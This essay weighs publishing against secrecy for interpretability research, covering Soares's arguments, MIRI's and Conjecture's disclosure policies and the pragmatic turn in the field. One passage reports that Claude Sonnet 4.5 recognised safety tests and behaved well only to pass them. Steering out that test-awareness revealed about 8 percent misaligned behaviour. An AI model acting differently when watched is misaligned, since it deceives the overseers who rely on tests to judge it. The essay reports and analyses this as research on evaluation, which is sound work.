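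Stephen Casper doubted that secret research was a good idea. He argued that work too risky to publish is often better left undone, because others may misuse or copy it, and that anyone who does take it on should have no stake in the profits that might come from it. He also questioned why interpretability should attract special suspicion when any basic research on machine learning could have the same side effects. Casper's advice makes sense if safer research can do the same job. But if Bushnaq was right that insights crucial for alignment may also be the dangerous ones, following that advice would mean giving up those insights.

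Olah had earlier hoped that understanding would replace trial and error. That hope offers another reason to publish, since the resulting models might be easier to understand as well as more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan thought this could be better than progress through scale and guesswork, but they expected people to modify the new designs by trial and error until they were hard to interpret again. The history of state space models is even less encouraging, because a finding about transformers helped inspire designs that interpretability researchers know less about. Barez and colleagues note that designs like Mamba raise questions that earlier work on transformers did not address, such as how a model stores information in its state. Some techniques carry over, with varying success.

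### Doubts about the benefit

Those who have replied so far have mostly assumed that interpretability helps with alignment. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël, an AI safety researcher, published a critique of almost every way people expected it to help. He and Bushnaq debated the subject the following month in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. One target was "enumerative safety", which means listing everything a model represents and checking that nothing dangerous is on the list. Charbel-Raphaël summarised the defence as saying that researchers should look for higher-level descriptions of how the network works, instead of going neuron by neuron, and seek mathematical guarantees about its behaviour at larger scale. The defence also included a comparison of interpretability to quantum mechanics, as a young science that deserved some patience. Bushnaq accepted this summary as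 only roughly right.

Doubts like these weaken the case for openness, because they suggest that the world gets less in return for the risk. *A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024) compares interpretability's popularity within alignment to the funding of the American space programme, whose rockets had much in common with nuclear missiles. The post suggests that AI companies support interpretability partly because it could improve their products.

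Commenters found problems with both halves of the comparison. Less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and NASA often started from rockets that the military had already designed. Interpretability also attracts people for other reasons, since its projects are well defined, give quick feedback and teach skills that lead to well-paid jobs. One commenter thought it had not yet led to any major capabilities advance that would not have happened otherwise, though he expected it to start helping as it improved. In a later review, the post's author mostly stood by the main claim, that interpretability is insufficient to save the world and has strong potential to boost capabilities. Anyone who holds that view has to reject Hobbhahn and Chan's proportionality, or at least believe that alignment needs far more understanding than capabilities do.

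### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's position also changed. In 2023 he hoped for a field that valued rigorous understanding of models and said he would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status. In 2025 he wrote that he no longer saw interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He also argued that year for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers work on specific safety problems without waiting for a complete account of the model and judge methods by how well they do on measurable tasks.

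His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses an example from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the written case for the new approach, this partly solved the problem and revealed misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 8 percent.

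Soares's ordering does not fit this case well. The researchers repaired a safety test for a frontier model without first learning how to build a stronger one. They succeeded because the job required so little understanding, and Nanda called their methods "incredibly stupid". But a better test is far from the strategic success Soares was writing about. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions found on one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. They rate pragmatic methods as moderately robust to a model that tries to deceive its examiners, and the ambitious search for complete understanding as highly robust. The pragmatic approach reveals less about how to improve AI, but it also offers weaker assurance against the failures that worry Soares most.

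*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a related problem. A tool that describes a model's activations in plain English might report that the model was thinking about being tested when nothing in the activations means that. The post argues that researchers should admit whether they are trying to understand the model or to improve a score. The choice of score also matters for Soares's warning, because a team that rewards whatever makes a model more useful could end up doing capabilities research without deciding to.

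### Dual-use in the 2026 survey

In their survey, Barez and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "inherently dual-use" but reject restricting the research. Their concern is that attackers can use the same methods as defenders. Methods for correcting a model's knowledge, for example, can also insert falsehoods. They advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing details of safety-critical mechanisms, and to work with developers to fix weaknesses before disclosing them. They treat dual use as a problem for responsible deployment and evaluation, and argue that open research lets outsiders check results and find failures.

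The survey elsewhere describes an example of such checking. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account. If the first team had shared its work with only a few trusted colleagues, these corrections might have come later or not at all.

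That is a drawback of the secrecy Soares proposed, but the survey doesn't compare it with the danger he described. It lists four categories of risk from interpretability, none of which is faster progress in capabilities: false confidence, tools that fail in deployment, attacks, and resources diverted from other safety work.

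## What keeping the research closed would require

Soares wanted researchers to be ready to stop publishing, but he did not specify how a closed group would work. By spring 2023, MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic had each adopted rules for deciding what to release.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by their effects. An insight that speeds up AI is a development hazard, his term for the risk that progress in some field gives people more powerful technology, which can do harm whoever gets it first. He distinguished this from an intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its position. One finding can pose both hazards,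 but they call for different precautions.

He also sorted hazards by how the information spreads. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create a risk, because a capable person can work out the details. With an attention hazard, the information is already public, and the danger comes from drawing attention to it.

Bostrom thought the best response to dangerous information is often to do nothing rather than suppress it. Clumsy secrecy can backfire because an adversary can infer from it that the secret is valuable, and policies that restrict information have often served the insiders who run them.

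### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Soares explained why in MIRI's *2018 Update*. MIRI worked mainly on theory, looking for clear concepts for stating the alignment problem, and he could not predict what else those concepts might lead to.

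Some insights might resemble interval arithmetic, which controls errors by calculating upper and lower bounds for every result but doesn't make computers faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares wanted insights of the first kind to spread as widely as possible, but was much less sure about spreading the second. It can take years to find out which kind an insight is, so he favoured possibly very long delays before sharing.

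Another of Soares's reasons for secrecy was its effect on how researchers think. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This evidence is only self-reported, but it led Soares to expect that secrecy would speed up MIRI's research overall, even though it would substantially hurt recruitment, outside feedback and funding.

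### When helping alignment more is not enough

This caution rests on a principle called differential technological development. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) describes it as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate ones that increase safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The principle seems to imply that a finding is worth publishing if it helps alignment more than capabilities, which was Hobbhahn and Chan's condition. Soares had already rejected that test in 2022, in *A note about differential technological development*.

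Soares imagined that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, however many people join. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. But if some research completed all 900 parallel person-years and also brought powerful AI two years closer, only 24 years would remain for the work that takes 25, and alignment could not be finished in time.

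Soares's clearest example of parallel work was many people using good inspection tools to study what an AI is thinking. On his model, much interpretability research therefore saves labour that more people could have supplied, and it may use up irreplaceable time.

One commenter asked whether building powerful AI also has a part that can't be sped up. If it does, and interpretability speeds up only the rest, powerful AI might arrive no sooner. Another replied that some interpretability work is sequential too, such as finding out how to interpret transformers. Soares called his model a toy, and its numbers are invented, so they can't be used to decide whether to publish a particular result. But anyone who accepts the model's structure needs to know how much sooner a finding would bring powerful AI, as well as how much it would help.

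### The closed network

Soares proposes a community of interpretability researchers who share freely with one another, keep dangerous findings from everyone else, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In a statement for Hobbhahn and Chan's post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, he said the promise should last until humanity understands intelligence "well enough to use that knowledge wisely". He said he would make this community large and thriving if he had "magic coordination powers".

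Keeping the research closed requires someone to decide who may see it. A commenter under *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* suggested central lists of trusted people and organisations, confidentiality agreements and perhaps a forum off the public internet. James Payor also favoured closure, by which he mostly meant keeping results within a single research group, because he had no better idea. He considered a website where authors would choose their readers, who would sign a promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but he could not picture it working.

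Members would also need to agree on what is dangerous. In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that if all researchers share whatever seems harmless on their own view of AI risk, either truly dangerous information will leak or groups with different views will stop talking to each other. Ruthenis suggested that researchers also withhold anything that is hazardous on someone else's view. In a network, that would nearly give the most worried member a veto over what is shared.

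The larger the network, the harder it is to keep a secret. If each of $n$ people keeps every secret with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that nothing leaks is

$$P(\text{no leak}) = p^n$$

Conjecture, an AI safety company, calculated the chance that 30 people would all keep a secret in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. If each is 99 percent reliable, the chance is 74 percent. At 95 percent reliability it drops to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. For a community of 300 people who are each 99 percent reliable, it is about 5 percent. Soares wanted both free sharing and a large community, but by this arithmetic he would have to limit one to preserve the other.

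Members might notice if a secret were published, but they would have trouble noticing that someone had used it in a model whose design is unpublished. Even if they learned that the model used a suspiciously similar idea, its developers might have discovered it independently. Conjecture could dismiss employees who leaked on purpose. For other organisations, it relied on the threat of a permanently ruined reputation, which seemed to be a strong enough deterrent in so small a field. A network would have to rely mostly on that threat, which deters people only if they expect to be caught.

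The promise not to use findings is hardest to keep for members who work at an AI developer, because an employer who pays for research normally expects to benefit from it. A member who refuses to hand over a result may lose their job, and one who hides it cannot openly test it on the employer's best models. The employer would therefore have to join the network too, and leave a profitable improvement unused while competitors used theirs. Even a group formed to work on alignment could be tempted to use its findings. A commenter on Soares's post thought such a group might end up leading the field in capabilities, and wanted people to discuss in advance how it should handle that.

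### One finding under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher solves superposition, and the solution also lets transformers run on much less compute. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, so a single neuron responds to unrelated things and is hard to interpret. Hobbhahn and Chan, who used this example, thought a breakthrough could greatly improve our understanding of language models and might also cut the compute they need tenfold.

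Conjecture's July 2022 policy set three levels of disclosure: secret, private and public. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities started as secret, so the kind of interpretability research Soares warns about would have too. An access document listed everyone who knew about a secret project, and they were to discuss it in person where possible and avoid writing things down. Other employees could learn that a colleague worked on secret projects, but nothing more. A coordinator, who was also the chief executive, had access to everything.

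To publish the solution, the researcher would first need everyone on the project and the coordinator to agree to make it "private", meaning shared with chosen groups. To make it public, the whole project team would have to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. One reader, who worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, warned that consulting outsiders turns days into months. He also thought that a chief executive who alone knows every secret has nobody to discuss strategy with.

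Conjecture also guarded against attention hazards. Its examples of presumptive infohazards include letting outsiders know that the company is interested in a published technique for training networks faster.

Anthropic's decision would be harder to predict. In 2023 Chris Olah explained that the company considered no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and had a formal review for difficult cases. The forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies* quotes his description. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe. The superposition result would presumably go to formal review, but since both the benefit and the risk are large, knowing the procedure isn't enough to predict whether Anthropic would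 publish it.

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote for individual researchers. They describe four increasingly large audiences: a few trusted people who receive a private document, readers of LessWrong and its sister site the Alignment Forum, readers of a public preprint server, and the audience of a major conference. They recommend initially sharing findings with high potential to advance capabilities only with the first group. In a footnote, they apply their ranking of risks to superposition, the overlap of concepts inside a model. A sparse coding scheme that separates those concepts seemed to them less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers.

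A solution that cuts compute would therefore start as a private document. The post doesn't say when to share it more widely, and work shared at the middle tiers spreads beyond its intended audience. One of Neel Nanda's results circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Nanda would probably have been less cautious with superposition, since he thought that understanding it better was "well worth the capabilities externalities".

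These rules all govern who may learn of a discovery, though they differ widely on who that is. None of them, as published or described, forbids the organisation that made the discovery from using it. Conjecture's list of hazards even includes revealing that the company has used a known technique to train networks faster, so the disclosure counts as the breach.

### What closure costs researchers

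Closed circles exclude newcomers and make it harder for members to judge them. MIRI expected to have fewer chances to test which collaborations worked. Secrecy also wears people down. Conjecture noted that most of its employees socialised mainly with colleagues and that much of their conversation was about their projects. It worried that someone who felt isolated would be more likely to leak, and considered giving people on secret projects a trusted confidant who knew only the outline.

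Keeping the research closed would also reduce the outside scrutiny that corrected the early accounts of how networks learn group operations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes a similar case, in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods were inconsistent.

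Some researchers also hold back useful work. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an October 2023 post, complained that slowing AI down was becoming an end in itself. It argued that the alignment community was "becoming paralyzed" because almost anything can be presented as speeding AI up. In the comments, its author blamed loss aversion, saying that people fear making the risk worse more than they look forward to reducing it. Projects abandoned for this reason are hard to count.

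MIRI had noticed a similar inhibition five years earlier and treated it as an argument for secrecy, because its researchers stopped holding back once they knew that their ideas would be kept private. Secrecy doesn't help independent researchers who have no trusted colleagues to share ideas with. If they are also afraid to publish, they may drop their ideas.

Soares had asked for less than this in *Request*, which he published in May 2023 and had planned to release after the interpretability post. *Request* asks people who push the frontier of AI capabilities directly and for its own sake to stop, but exempts those who do so as a regrettable side effect of alignment research. One participant in the debate wanted researchers to measure such side effects rather than trust their own judgement. They would record whether a method improves a safety goal, general capabilities or both. This could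 work well for a training method, but it would not have flagged the discovery of induction heads, which improved no model until other people used the idea to design one.

### What companies publish and what they keep

AI companies still publish interpretability research, sometimes together. Sharkey and colleagues, who published a survey of the field's open problems in January 2025, include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, could use Anthropic's internal test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example in a talk because Anthropic had made it public. Goodfire published its probe-based training method in 2026. Anyone who downloads OpenAI's GPT-OSS can inspect its modified attention formula.

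What AI companies withhold is harder to establish. People who answered the 2023 forum thread believed that Anthropic did not publish capabilities research and that OpenAI was doing roughly the same, though they knew of no written policy at OpenAI. Another forum user pointed out that a company could announce a formal review that was weak in practice, and suggested letting an outside auditor read the rules and publish a verdict. The number of published papers is a poor guide, because if Hobbhahn and Chan are right that a few findings have most of the impact, a company could publish nearly everything and still withhold the results that matter most.

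Companies also keep discoveries secret to stop competitors from using them. In Bostrom's terms, they are guarding against an intellectual property hazard, whereas Soares is worried about a development hazard. Trade secrecy keeps a finding from outsiders but lets the company's own capabilities teams use it, so it meets only half of what Soares asked. At a leading developer, that may be the less important half, because those teams are the best placed to advance AI capabilities. Trade secrecy also prevents outside safety researchers from using or checking the finding.

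Such secrecy keeps an improvement from spreading to every developer at once, but the protection may not last. Bostrom describes a country that is far ahead in military technology but can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemy. If it introduces new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. An AI company that used secret findings to build stronger models could start the same process.

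In a comment on his 2022 note, Soares credited Anthropic with doing the best job of not advancing the public frontier. That spring the company had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. It has since released many Claude models. A commitment about the public frontier also never covered what its researchers learned in private.

To meet the other half of Soares's request, a company would need a barrier between its interpretability researchers and the people who make its models more capable. Conjecture's access lists show that a company can hide projects from its own staff. But a safety finding is often useful only if the company changes how it trains its models, and the barrier is meant to keep out the people who do the training. Someone also has to decide who gets access. The chief executive had the final say at Conjecture, but at a company that sells AI, the chief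 executive is also the person who most wants a cheaper and stronger model.
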